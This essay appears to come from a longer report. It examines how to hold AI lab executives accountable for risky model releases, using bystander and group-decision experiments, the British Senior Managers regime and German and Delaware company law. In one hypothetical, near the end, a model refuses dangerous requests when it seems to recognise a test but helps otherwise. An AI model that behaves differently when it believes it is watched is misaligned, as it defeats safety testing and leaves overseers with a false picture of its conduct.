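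After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risk they were supposed to reduce. Guards may leave the work to each other, one of them may be working for the attackers, and the people who run the site may take more chances because they feel well protected. Similarly, a head of product at an AI lab might schedule a riskier launch because two executives now have to check it.

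*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards are then 84% effective as a group, but five are only 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces everyone's remaining effectiveness by 15%. Five guards are then about 92% effective as a group. If the reduction is only 5%, a large enough group is almost perfect. There were no public data on which version was closest to the truth.

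Having more colleagues can also make people braver. Bunn cites guards at American nuclear plants who said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. With more guards, they might have been willing to stay. A head of security who has to oppose the chief executive alone is in a somewhat similar position, and sharing the duty with another executive could make her less likely to give way. This seems a better argument for joint accountability than the hope that two people will find more faults than one.

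Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that an earlier article in the same journal, perhaps Sagan's, had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He divided failures of redundancy into those where one failure causes another and those with a common outside cause. Two executives who rely on the same faulty test report can both be wrong, however careful they are, because their errors have a common cause. If the head of security signs wrongly and the head of product signs because he has seen that signature, one failure causes the other. A lab could reduce both problems by giving the two executives separate evidence and asking each to decide before seeing the other's answer.

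There is good evidence that people hold back when others could act. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students from New York University alone in small rooms, supposedly to discuss college life with others over an intercom. A recording then made it seem that one of the others was having a seizure and asking for help. Of the 13 students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the recording cut out. This fell to 62% of the 26 who believed there was one other listener, and 31% of the 13 who believed there were four others.

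The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still trying to decide whether to act. The two researchers also suggested that when several people were listening, each could expect less of the blame and could assume that somebody else was already getting help.

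For the victim, however, having more listeners almost made up for their hesitation. By Darley and Latané's formula and figures, the chance that at least one person helps is about 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The main disadvantage of a larger group was delay. After 45 seconds, a lone listener would have gone for help about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have. If five executives learn that criminals are using their model to attack hospitals, one of them will probably act in the end, but the delay could matter a great deal.

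A 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, which combined several decades of bystander studies, confirmed that people help less when others are present, but the effect was weaker in emergencies that people thought were dangerous. The effect may therefore be stronger for small warnings about a model that arrive slowly than for an open crisis, since it is less obvious that anyone needs to act on them.

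### Sharing a decision

Unlike a bystander, who fails to prevent a harm, a lab that releases a dangerous model helps cause one. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people are more willing to cause harm as a group. They offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to let a healthy mouse die. (The laboratory mice were surplus and would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.) Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, without talking, and if any member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died.

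Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In groups, 58.6% took it, and every mouse in every group died. If deciding in a group had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

Most of the last result comes from the voting rule, under which one person taking the money was enough to kill the group's mice. If eight people each take the money 46% of the time, as people did when deciding alone, the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99%. Almost all of the groups' mice would therefore have died even if being in a group had changed nobody's mind. If all eight had needed to agree, and each had chosen as people did alone, the mice would have died in about one group in 500. People might take the money more readily under that rule, expecting somebody else to refuse, but even if 80% did, the mice would die in only about one group in six.

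For a lab, this suggests that who can stop a release matters more than how responsible people feel. If any one of several executives can approve a release, adding executives makes a bad release more likely. If all of them have to approve it, adding executives makes a bad release less likely, unless they start relying on each other to object. Anthropic's joint decision on Risk Reports probably follows the safer rule, which requires everyone's approval.

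Falk and colleagues also asked people in the groups how likely it was that the other seven would all refuse the money. Those who thought this unlikely were much more willing to take it. The reasoning is that if someone else will kill the mice anyway, refusing only costs you €10. Thompson rejected the same excuse. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, went to prison for helping to hide the energy company's losses. He said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, but that this did not excuse him.

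A second experiment used a charity donation instead of mice. People chose between taking €10 for themselves and having €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer, and they were again more selfish in groups. When they made the decision a second time, people in groups became even more selfish, but people deciding alone did not. In another version, people decided in turn, and almost everyone who learned that someone before them had taken the money took it too. If executives behave similarly, the first person to speak about a release has a lot of influence.

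### Individual and collective accountability in groups

Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld (1991), in *Managing Group Decision Making Processes*, compared individual with collective accountability directly, whereas Darley and Latané and Falk and colleagues didn't make anyone answer for what they did. They studied groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree drives out criticism. Among their subjects, 140 social science students in the Netherlands, some expected to answer individually for the group's decision, some collectively, and others not at all.

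Under experimental conditions that encouraged groups to avoid a difficult choice, individual accountability reduced groupthink more than collective accountability did. Kroon and colleagues argued that members who were individually accountable couldn't leave responsibility to the group. Collective accountability was still better than none. Accountable groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally among their members, and made less risky decisions. All of these effects would be useful in an executive team arguing over a release, although the difficulty of agreeing would make its meetings longer.

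A year later, *Group Versus Individual Decision Making* (Kroon, Van Kreveld and Rabbie, 1992) again found that accountability reduced groupthink, but this time individual accountability was no better than collective. Groups of men also responded more to accountability than groups of women did. It would be unwise to choose between individual and collective accountability based on two experiments with conflicting results. In both, though, either kind was better than none, and at most labs it isn't clear that the executive team as a whole now answers to anyone for a release.

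In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. It works best when people know, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience. It also helps if they don't know what the audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed and cares more about how they decided than about the outcome.

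An executive who answers only to the chief executive usually knows what the chief executive wants to hear and is likely to find reasons to support it. If she learns that the board has questions about a decision only after she has made it, she will defend what she did. A board committee is more likely to make her think carefully if it tells her beforehand that it will ask how she reached her decision, and does not reveal its own opinion.

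The advice to judge how people decide also fits the worked example. A careless head of security has a 5% chance of an incident in a year, so in 95% of years nothing happens and she looks as good as a careful one. A board that waits for incidents will learn very little about its executives, and might dismiss one who was careful and unlucky. After every important release, the board can review how they made their decisions.

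### Students and executives

Almost all participants in these experiments were students, and many were strangers to each other. Executives at a lab know each other well, have defined jobs and meet almost every day. The stakes of their decisions are also far higher than €10.

The ability to talk probably makes the largest difference. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment couldn't find out whether anyone else had gone for help, and the researchers thought communication might have counteracted the effect. An executive can ask whether someone has told the board. Defined jobs should also help, because a head of security can't easily persuade herself that a security problem belongs to someone else. For these reasons, an executive team would probably be less passive in an emergency than the 31% in the largest groups suggests.

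Other differences suggest the opposite. The students would have lost little by leaving the room, whereas an executive who delays a release may lose a bonus and annoy the people she works with. Friends on a team also find it harder than strangers do to accuse one another. In the charity experiment, repeating the decision made people in groups behave worse, so executives may not learn to be careful just by making many decisions together.

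Professionals who have clear duties and can talk by radio can make the same mistake as the students. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) uses the case to discuss how much a second check helps. The second pilot was supposed to confirm independently what the helicopters were, but he couldn't see them clearly and said only that he saw two. Carroll writes that each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

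So the experiments are a reasonable guide to what can go wrong in an executive team, but not to how often it will. A lab could measure some of this by planting known faults in a model's safeguards, giving some versions to one reviewer and others to two, and counting how many faults the reviewers find in each case. Bunn wanted nuclear sites to do something similar, using their mock attacks to learn how guards perform in groups of different sizes.

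## What has naming responsible managers done in banking?

British banks offer evidence about real executives, unlike the experiments on shared responsibility. Since March 2016, their senior managers have had to accept written responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who neglects them. If the lab in the hospital case had been a British bank, a regulator would have held a document listing the head of security's responsibilities.

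### Why Britain changed its rules

In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the British government had to rescue several banks, and its cash outlay peaked at £133 billion. A later scandal, in which traders had manipulated the interest rate benchmark Libor, led Parliament to set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or, when they couldn't, by "hiding behind collective decision-making". New Statesman's *Five questions answered* (2013) quotes the commission's remark that executives who knew they would not be punished for what they could not see "promptly donned the blindfolds".

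This is the problem of many hands, and executives made it worse. They had little reason to ask for a clear division of responsibilities because a vague one protected them all.

Regulators already had to approve people for important jobs in banks. But according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, this gave a largely illusory impression of control, because in practice nobody held meaningful responsibilities. HBOS, one of the largest banks, came close to collapse in 2008. By the time the Commission reported, the regulator had fined one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending, but neither of the chief executives he had worked for.

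The Commission wanted every bank to assign each key responsibility to a particular senior person, arguing that otherwise nobody would be accountable. That person would remain responsible even after delegating the work or leaving the decision to a committee.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that if a regulator successfully took action against a bank, the responsible managers would have to show they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Lawyers objected, and CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) argued that banks usually take key decisions collectively and that reversing the burden looked like changing the rules to win the game. Parliament first accepted the reversal, then dropped it in 2016 before regulators had used it. It kept another of the Commission's ideas, a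 crime of reckless management with a prison sentence of up to seven years, which applies only if the bank fails. Prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

### How the regime works

The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The PRA, part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The FCA oversees how financial companies treat customers and markets.

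The regime starts with a list of senior roles. Every bank must have a chief executive, a finance chief and a chair, who must be three different people. Larger banks also have approved heads of risk, internal audit, operations and major business areas. The list includes some outside directors, such as the chair of the risk committee. A regulator must approve each person before they start, and approval is usually permanent.

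It is hard to tell how often the PRA would have refused a candidate, because firms can withdraw an application before it decides. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that the regulator received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and that firms withdrew 98. Because firms could withdraw, the PRA had never formally rejected anyone. It interviewed only about 5% of candidates.

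Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities. Some duties come with the role, so the finance chief always answers for the bank's financial resources. The regulators also list duties that a bank must assign to one of its senior managers, including whistleblowing, outsourcing and the bank's culture. A second document, the Management Responsibilities Map, shows how the senior managers' duties fit together, which should expose the gaps between owners that Schuett warned about.

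A bank must itself certify every year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs if they could do serious harm. It must also ask previous employers for references covering six years, so that someone with a bad record can't simply move to another bank.

A senior manager has to take reasonable steps, but she does not have to guarantee a good result. To punish her for a failure in her area, a regulator must show that the bank broke a rule, that she was then responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that she did not do what someone in her position could reasonably have done. Separate conduct rules require managers to take reasonable steps to control their area and to delegate sensibly.

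This standard is close to the exemption for careful executives in the $10 million penalty example. In the hospital case, the head of security could produce her request for a three-week delay, though a regulator might ask why she then gave way. The head of product would have to explain why it was reasonable to release a model with untested account checks, and the chief executive would have to explain letting him do it. None of them could use the fact that it was a joint decision as a defense.

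### Sharing and splitting a responsibility

The regulators prefer one person per role, but they allow exceptions. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2018) distinguishes sharing a role from splitting it.

When two people share a role, each is accountable for all of it. The PRA gives the example of two co-heads of a bank's wholesale division. Everyone below them reports to both, but one concentrates on shares and the other on bonds, currencies and commodities. If something goes wrong on the shares side, the regulator may ask both to show that they took reasonable steps. It can take account of who concentrated on what, so the co-head who looked after bonds may need to have done less to prevent the failure.

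This partly answers the objection that joint accountability is unfair. Both people have the same duty, but what counts as reasonable depends on what each could see and do. But two co-heads may disagree afterwards about who was concentrating on what.

The PRA generally did not let banks split a role so that each person answered for only part of it. It made an exception for the head of operations and technology, which was too broad a job for one person at some banks. Up to three equally senior people could divide that role, provided that their written statements made each person's part clear and the parts together covered the whole role.

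People at different levels can't share a role. If the head of share trading reports to the head of wholesale banking, only the head of wholesale banking can hold the approved role for that business. The same rule would have an unexpected result at OpenAI, where the accountable executive for safety would be Chen, who runs research, not Jain, who is two levels below him. Jain would still answer to her superiors, but a regulator would start with Chen.

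### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but continued to use Lloyds' computer systems. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, then bought TSB and planned to move it to a new system that Sabadell's own technology company, SABIS, would build and run. TSB moved its customers' data over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully.

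In December 2022 the two regulators together fined TSB £48.65 million. Four months later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He appears to be the only TSB executive either regulator punished over the migration.

Many other people took part in the decision. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes an executive committee whose members each had to confirm in writing that their department was ready. The risk department and internal audit gave opinions, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. A 972-page memorandum drew on all of this and recommended that the bank go ahead. The board received it on 18 April, two days before the migration weekend.

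The executives' written confirmations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph declaring that SABIS was prepared, that it had confirmed this to him, and that he was satisfied he could rely on the confirmation. This fell to him because, under his Statement of Responsibilities, he and another senior manager had split the duty to comply with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and his part included the relationship with SABIS.

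The PRA examined the evidence behind his paragraph. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical. On 4 April it asked these four to confirm they were ready. Three replied within a day and the fourth on 10 April, and all but one mentioned work or tests still to be done. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests. The PRA decided that these assurances were partly statements of good intention or expectation, when Abarca needed evidence of completed work. He didn't check whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' assurances, and he didn't ask for an updated letter before the board decided.

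Abarca had also had warnings, because services that moved to the new system early, including cash machines and the mobile app, had run into trouble. In October 2017, he and other executives reported that recovery from some of these incidents was too slow. The PRA thought he should then have had TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could run the whole bank.

A head of security would make much the same mistake if she told her board that the account checks would work because an engineer expected them to pass.

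The PRA did not find that Abarca had been reckless or dishonest, and he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017. Before joining TSB he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he was overseeing a supplier he used to run. The PRA recorded this but did not treat it as a breach, though it insisted that a bank must check a supplier from its own group as carefully as any other.

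The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's income of about £777,000 in the last tax year before the migration, then took off 30% because he settled early. The fine therefore came to a little over a tenth of one year's income, and he paid it five years after the migration. By the previous section's arithmetic, a penalty of that size would justify only cheap precautions. The public record of the case may well have harmed him more than the fine did.

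The case shows how the written statements help identify who was responsible. TSB had recorded in advance which executive was in charge of SABIS, so investigators didn't have to find him among a dozen executives and could concentrate on what he had done.

But it also shows that a precise statement of responsibilities can narrow an investigation too much. In October 2017 the chief risk officer had warned the board in a monthly report that TSB still did not understand its exposure to SABIS and the subcontractors. The directors and the other executives knew this and went ahead. They may all have acted reasonably, since they were entitled to some trust in the executive whose job was to understand that exposure. The regulator may also have found it easiest to pursue the person whose responsibilities were stated most clearly. It began investigating because the migration failed, and if the system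 had worked, the same weak letter would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Australia and Ireland

The PRA noted that by 2020 Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore had adopted similar regimes and Ireland was planning one. Australia and Ireland have each clearly answered a question about sharing responsibility.

Australia introduced an accountability regime for banks in 2018. Its wider successor, the Financial Accountability Regime, has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches in their areas. Those who hold the same responsibility are jointly accountable for it.

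In practice this resembles the British treatment of co-heads, except that a British bank has to justify sharing as an exception, while in Australia any overlap automatically makes executives jointly accountable. If a bank's heads of technology and operations both have "customer data" in their statements, each is accountable for all of it, perhaps without the bank having intended that. This gives both executives a reason to read each other's statements. It may also encourage them to narrow their own until nobody is fully responsible for the difficult part, and the regulators then have to look for gaps between the statements.

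Australia also uses different penalties. The government considered fining executives who fail in their own duties but dropped the idea. Instead, regulators can disqualify an executive, and the company must reduce her bonus. Disqualification is a harsher penalty than Abarca's fine, but a regulator may hesitate to end an executive's career because she failed to check one letter properly.

Ireland passed its law in 2023, after banks had overcharged thousands of customers on mortgages. Its Senior Executive Accountability Regime has applied to banks, insurers and some investment firms since July 2024, and individual duties for outside directors followed a year later. These duties add to the board's collective responsibility rather than replace it. If an Irish bank's board approves a reckless plan, the executive responsible for that area is still answerable for it, and so are the other directors.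 The law also lets the central bank act against an individual without first proving that she took part in her firm's breach.

Britain has kept collective responsibility alongside individual accountability. Some directors feared this would create a two-tier board, in which members with named duties had a different status from the rest. The PRA had seen no such trend by 2020, and most of the firms it surveyed thought individual and collective accountability complemented each other.

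Singapore's financial regulator took a softer approach. Its guidelines, in force since 2021, ask firms to identify who is responsible for what. They carry no penalties of their own, but a firm that ignores them may face closer supervision.

### Did bankers change their behaviour?

Most of the published evidence comes from the PRA's 2020 evaluation. The PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. It also surveyed its own supervisors and used a staff survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body.

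| Statement | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The regime has improved behaviour in the industry | Senior managers who oversee the regime at their firm | 94% agreed |
| The same | Staff who run the regime at their firm | 96% agreed |
| It has made it easier, at least occasionally, to hold people to account | Staff who run the regime at their firm | 94% agreed |
| It has made the industry more averse to risk | Staff who run the regime at their firm | About half agreed |
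| It has helped me hold individuals to account | The PRA's supervisors, 2019 | About 70% agreed |
| Senior leaders here take responsibility, especially if things go wrong | Employees of banks and building societies | 58% agreed in 2016, 66% in 2019 |

The survey's main weakness is that firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules, which the PRA admitted was a reason for caution, and that the senior managers who judged the regime so favourably were in charge of making it work. Sample size is a smaller concern. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions, but a well-chosen sample of 120 can be quite accurate, and most of the invited firms replied.

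The employees' answers are more persuasive because they had no obvious reason to please the PRA. But the increase was only eight percentage points in three years. Over that period, the Banking Standards Board began surveying a wider group of employees, memories of the crisis were fading, and other rules were changing. In 2019, a third of the staff still didn't agree that their leaders take responsibility.

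In the survey, 94% of firms reported better handovers when one senior manager replaced another, and 79% reported clearer responsibilities on the board. These claims are easier to believe than a general statement about behaviour, because a firm can check whether a handover has a written record. Better handovers would be useful at OpenAI, where the head of preparedness has changed several times.

Supervisors at the PRA also increasingly asked, in letters to banks after important meetings, which senior manager would deal with each risk. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, told bankers in 2018 that it would ask who was "on the hook" and what would happen if that person failed. The regime may do more good through hundreds of such letters than through an occasional fine, though this would be hard to prove.

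No academic study seems to have settled whether the regime reduced misconduct or made banks safer. The effect would be hard to measure because all British banks joined on the same day, leaving no similar banks outside the regime for comparison. Large insurers did not join fully until December 2018, but their senior managers were already under a similar regime. Most other financial companies joined in December 2019, just before the pandemic distorted comparisons. Bank failures are also rare, so any effect on them could take decades to show.

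### Few cases

The small number of punishments gives critics a good argument. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports figures that Bovill, a consultancy, obtained from the FCA. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine. Bovill contrasted this with the nearly 50,000 firms under the regime, which is a little unfair because about 48,000 of them had joined only nine months earlier.

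The PRA's count was similar. Between January 2016 and December 2020 it opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it had finished by then mainly concerned older rules. Firms seldom disciplined their senior managers either. In four and a half years they told the PRA of only 16 cases, although there were about 7,850 approved senior roles. The PRA called the number of notifications modest.

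The early fine was presumably the total of £642,430 that the two regulators imposed in 2018 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases concerned things Staley himself had done or approved. The Commission had been more worried about executives who let their part of a bank go wrong and then blamed the committee, and Abarca's case is more relevant to that problem.

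The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly for supervision, that cases take years, and that the possibility of punishment affects managers who never face it. This is reasonable up to a point, since a low number of cases could mean either that managers behave well or that the regime is too weak for anyone to fear. But the threat has to be credible, and an executive who expects to have changed jobs before an investigation ends, and to lose about a tenth of a year's pay if it succeeds, may not worry much about it.

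### Deterred candidates

Good candidates mostly kept accepting senior jobs, despite worries before the regime began that they would refuse them. In the 2020 survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few mentioned trouble finding heads of operations and chief risk officers, and a few thought fewer people wanted to be outside directors. Firms also found it harder to recruit from technology companies, where people were less used to such rules, though some put this down to high demand for these recruits' skills.

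Some people the PRA interviewed thought firms might make a safe choice when replacing a departing manager, picking someone from a similar background to get through approval more easily. The PRA had no data to confirm or reject this.

AI labs would have more reason than banks to worry that the regime would drive people away. A banker who dislikes the regime has few attractive employers in Britain outside it, but the small number of people who could run safety at a leading lab could move to another country, join a university or start their own company. The reasonable-steps standard should reassure some of them if they believe regulators will apply it fairly.

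### Paperwork and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Half the firms in the 2020 survey said the regime had increased risk aversion, and some blamed unclear expectations about documents. A manager who may have to prove in five years that she was careful will keep every email and ask for another report. The Commission wanted some of this caution. But paperwork can also hinder a board, as it did at TSB, where directors received 972 pages that did not include the letter from SABIS. In the survey, however, 93% of firms said that people at the right level were still taking decisions, which suggests that managers were not passing everything upwards.

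The British government eventually sided with those who complained about the regime's burden. In July 2025, it consulted on reforms as part of a plan to grow financial services. The government and the two regulators have since aimed to halve the burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that most of the 58 respondents wanted the certification of more junior staff removed from the law. Large firms described thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate itself had become a formality.

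The government plans to do this and let the regulators write lighter rules. It also plans to let banks appoint some senior managers by notifying a regulator instead of waiting for approval, and to move the detailed requirements for Statements of Responsibilities from the law to the regulators' rulebooks. These changes need legislation, which HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) describes as part of a wider financial services measure.

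According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026), most of the regulators' first changes to the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect on 24 April 2026, and the FCA expected to consult on a second set later that year. The first set covers matters such as criminal record checks, references, responsibility maps and temporary cover for absent managers. Slow approvals were a common complaint about the regime, but approval times had already improved by then. In the latest quarterly figures published by the FCA (2026), the PRA decided 98% of applications within two months.

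The duty to take reasonable steps remains, and people a bank appoints by notification will have the same duties as those a regulator approves. So after ten years, ministers want to spend much less on forms and on checking junior staff, but they still want a named person in charge of each area. The industry's support for this is only modest evidence that naming managers does any good, because banks have already paid to set up the system and some fear that a replacement would be just as burdensome.

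Some respondents warned that if regulators cut the number of senior roles too far, some risks would have no clear owner, particularly in complicated international groups, and the remaining managers would be accountable for too much. The government decided that it needed no new law on this point because the regulators can already change the number of roles.

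## How do company law and pay make officers answer for one another?

British regulators hold individuals responsible by default and let banks assign a responsibility to more than one person only as an exception, whereas German company law makes managers responsible as a group. A large German company has a management board that runs it and a supervisory board that appoints the managers and can remove them for good cause. Under the Stock Corporation Act, the members of the management board run the company jointly. They can divide up work such as finance and sales, but the company's rules can't allow one member to overrule a majority of the others. A German finance chief therefore doesn't legally report to the chief executive, although a forceful chief executive can still be hard to oppose.

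Dividing the work among board members changes each member's duty but doesn't end it. The head of sales may normally trust the head of finance to run her department. But he has to stay informed about it, ask questions if he sees a warning sign, and take the matter to the whole board if the answers are poor.

Members who breach their duties are jointly and severally liable to the company, so it can demand the whole loss from any one of them, who can then ask the others in breach for their shares. A member who took proper care pays nothing, but has to prove that care if it is disputed, much as British bankers would have had to under the rule that Parliament dropped.

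Executives who are liable under German law may end up splitting the bill, and in the example of the $10 million penalty, a split like that made care not worth its cost. But an executive can't count on her colleagues being able to pay their shares, and she owes nothing if she is careful. Insurance weakens the incentive to be careful more than splitting does. If a company insures its management board, the law requires each member to bear at least 10% of a loss, up to a cap of at least one and a half years' fixed salary, but members can buy their own insurance for that part.

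### The judgment against Heinz-Joachim Neubürger

Neubürger was finance chief of Siemens, the German engineering company, from 1998 to 2006. Siemens had kept secret "black accounts" since the 1980s, according to Mondaq's *The responsibility of managing directors*, and its staff used such money to bribe customers abroad. Siemens eventually paid about $1.6 billion in fines over the affair. It then sued Neubürger for €15 million (Krüger and Quecke, 2015, *The "Siemens/Neubürger judgement" of Munich Regional Court I and its practical implications*).

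He controlled the finance department, and as a member of the management board he heard about suspected bribery and could put it on the agenda. He did not run the divisions that paid the bribes, and the court did not find that he had ordered any. He also could not have forced a new system for preventing bribery on those divisions by himself, because that required a board decision.

The Munich court still ordered Neubürger to pay the full €15 million in December 2013. According to Mondaq (2015), it held that the management board should have checked whether its compliance system worked and then improved it, because suspicions of bribery kept recurring. Freshfields' *Compliance duties on German boards* says each member individually had to make sure the board adopted a working system. If his colleagues would not listen, Neubürger was supposed to go to the supervisory board.

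The court also criticised Siemens for not making clear which board member was mainly responsible for compliance. British bankers had used similarly vague responsibilities as an excuse, but the Munich court treated the vagueness as one of the problems Neubürger had failed to fix.

The judgment makes collective accountability look fairer than it did in the hospital case, where the head of revenue had never heard about the request for a delay. A court following the Munich approach would probably not expect her to have known that the account checks were untested. It could ask whether she had made sure the executive team had a way to hear about serious safety objections, and what she did about any that reached her, since she could have done both without understanding account checks.

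Neubürger appealed, and the parties settled before a higher court ruled. He agreed to pay €2.5 million, a sixth of the original award. Other former board members had settled years earlier, including two former chief executives, Heinrich von Pierer for €5 million and Klaus Kleinfeld for €2 million. The law would have let Siemens collect a whole loss from one person, but the company negotiated a different amount with each of them.

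The settlement kept the judgment from taking legal effect, but Freshfields says lawyers have used the judgment as a yardstick ever since. It is not a very exact yardstick, so an executive may learn only in court what she should have done. Taylor Wessing (2022) notes that Germany has no general statute on what a compliance system must contain, apart from some special rules for finance. Fleischer (2014), in *Aktienrechtliche Compliance-Pflichten*, cites two commentators who dismiss the compliance duties that legal writers list as more or less empty formulas.

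The same court went further in September 2024, in a case about Wirecard, a collapsed payments company. Schulenburg writes in *Increased liability for board members* that the ruling set stricter duties for board members over loans and over supervising one another. The court ordered three former members of the management board to pay €140 million between them over money lent to a business partner in Singapore. One of them, Susanne Steidl, had been in charge of products. This was a first-instance ruling, like the one against Neubürger, but it shows that a German head of product can be held liable for a very large sum over a lending decision.

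### Delaware and the McDonald's ruling

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs what their officers owe them. (Microsoft is a Washington company and SpaceX, which owns xAI, a Texan one, and courts in those states can take a different view.)

Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, Delaware directors have had a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and they must respond to the "red flags" (warning signs) it produces. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) was the first decision to hold expressly that officers have this duty too.

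The officer was David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company dismissed him for cause in 2019. According to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery finds that non-director officers have oversight duties*, his job included providing a safe and respectful workplace. Shareholders claimed that he had ignored sexual harassment across the company and harassed employees himself. He replied that Delaware law did not recognise oversight claims against officers, but the judge, Travis Laster, disagreed.

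Laster reasons mainly that directors meet only occasionally and depend on officers for information. If officers had no duty to look for problems and report them, the directors' own duty would accomplish little.

However, an officer's duty in Delaware usually covers only their own area. The head of human resources has to watch for harassment and the finance chief for false accounts, and each must either deal with a red flag or report it upwards. The chief executive's duty extends to the whole company. This division of responsibility is close to what most companies already have. Laster added that an especially serious warning might oblige an officer to speak up even if it concerned someone else's area.

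### A security head who sees a safety warning

In the hospital case, the head of security told the chief executive about the untested account checks in her own area. Under the McDonald's ruling, an officer may report a red flag upwards instead of fixing it, so she has probably done her duty, even though she then gave way. The chief executive must now respond to the warning in good faith.

An officer's duty is less clear when a warning concerns someone else's area. Suppose the head of security's staff notice in a new model's records that it refuses dangerous requests when it seems to recognise a test, but often helps with them otherwise. Testing the model is the head of safety's job, so in Delaware the head of security might have no duty to act unless a court considered the warning serious enough for Laster's exception. She could sensibly send it to the head of safety and the chief executive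 in writing, which would take ten minutes and remove most of the doubt about whether she had met her duty.

If the lab were a German company and its head of security sat on the management board, telling the head of safety about a danger would not be enough. She would also have to find out what he did about it and, if he did nothing convincing, raise it with the whole board. German law is better suited to dangers that fall between two departments, which is where Schuett expected gaps. But it also takes up more of everyone's time, and the head of security would have less time for her own work if she had to keep checking on the head of safety.

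A chief executive or finance chief clearly counts as an officer under Delaware law, but some of a lab's other leaders may not. For example, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, who reports to Altman through two executives, may legally be an ordinary employee with narrower duties. The oversight duty for safety would then fall on Chen or Altman, and a lab could change which executives have that duty just by changing its organisation chart.

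### Why these claims rarely succeed

A shareholder who sues an officer for ignoring a red flag must show that the officer knew about it and either consciously did nothing or responded in a way she knew was inadequate. Delaware judges call this bad faith. Even extreme carelessness is not enough for this claim, although a company can sue an officer for gross negligence under a separate duty of care. In the hospital case, a chief executive who honestly thought the checks would probably work has a good defence to an oversight claim, however poor that judgement was.

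Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder must normally also ask the directors to bring it, or show that at least half of them couldn't consider the request impartially. The case against Fairhurst failed on this requirement. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings about harassment. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains that the directors, who no longer faced claims themselves, could decide impartially whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so Laster dismissed the claim against him too. The case established that officers have a duty of oversight, but it ended without a finding that Fairhurst had breached his.

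Segway, the scooter company, avoided this obstacle later in 2023 by suing its own former president. It claimed she had ignored signs of trouble with its customer accounts. The court dismissed the claim anyway, because these were ordinary business problems and nothing suggested bad faith.

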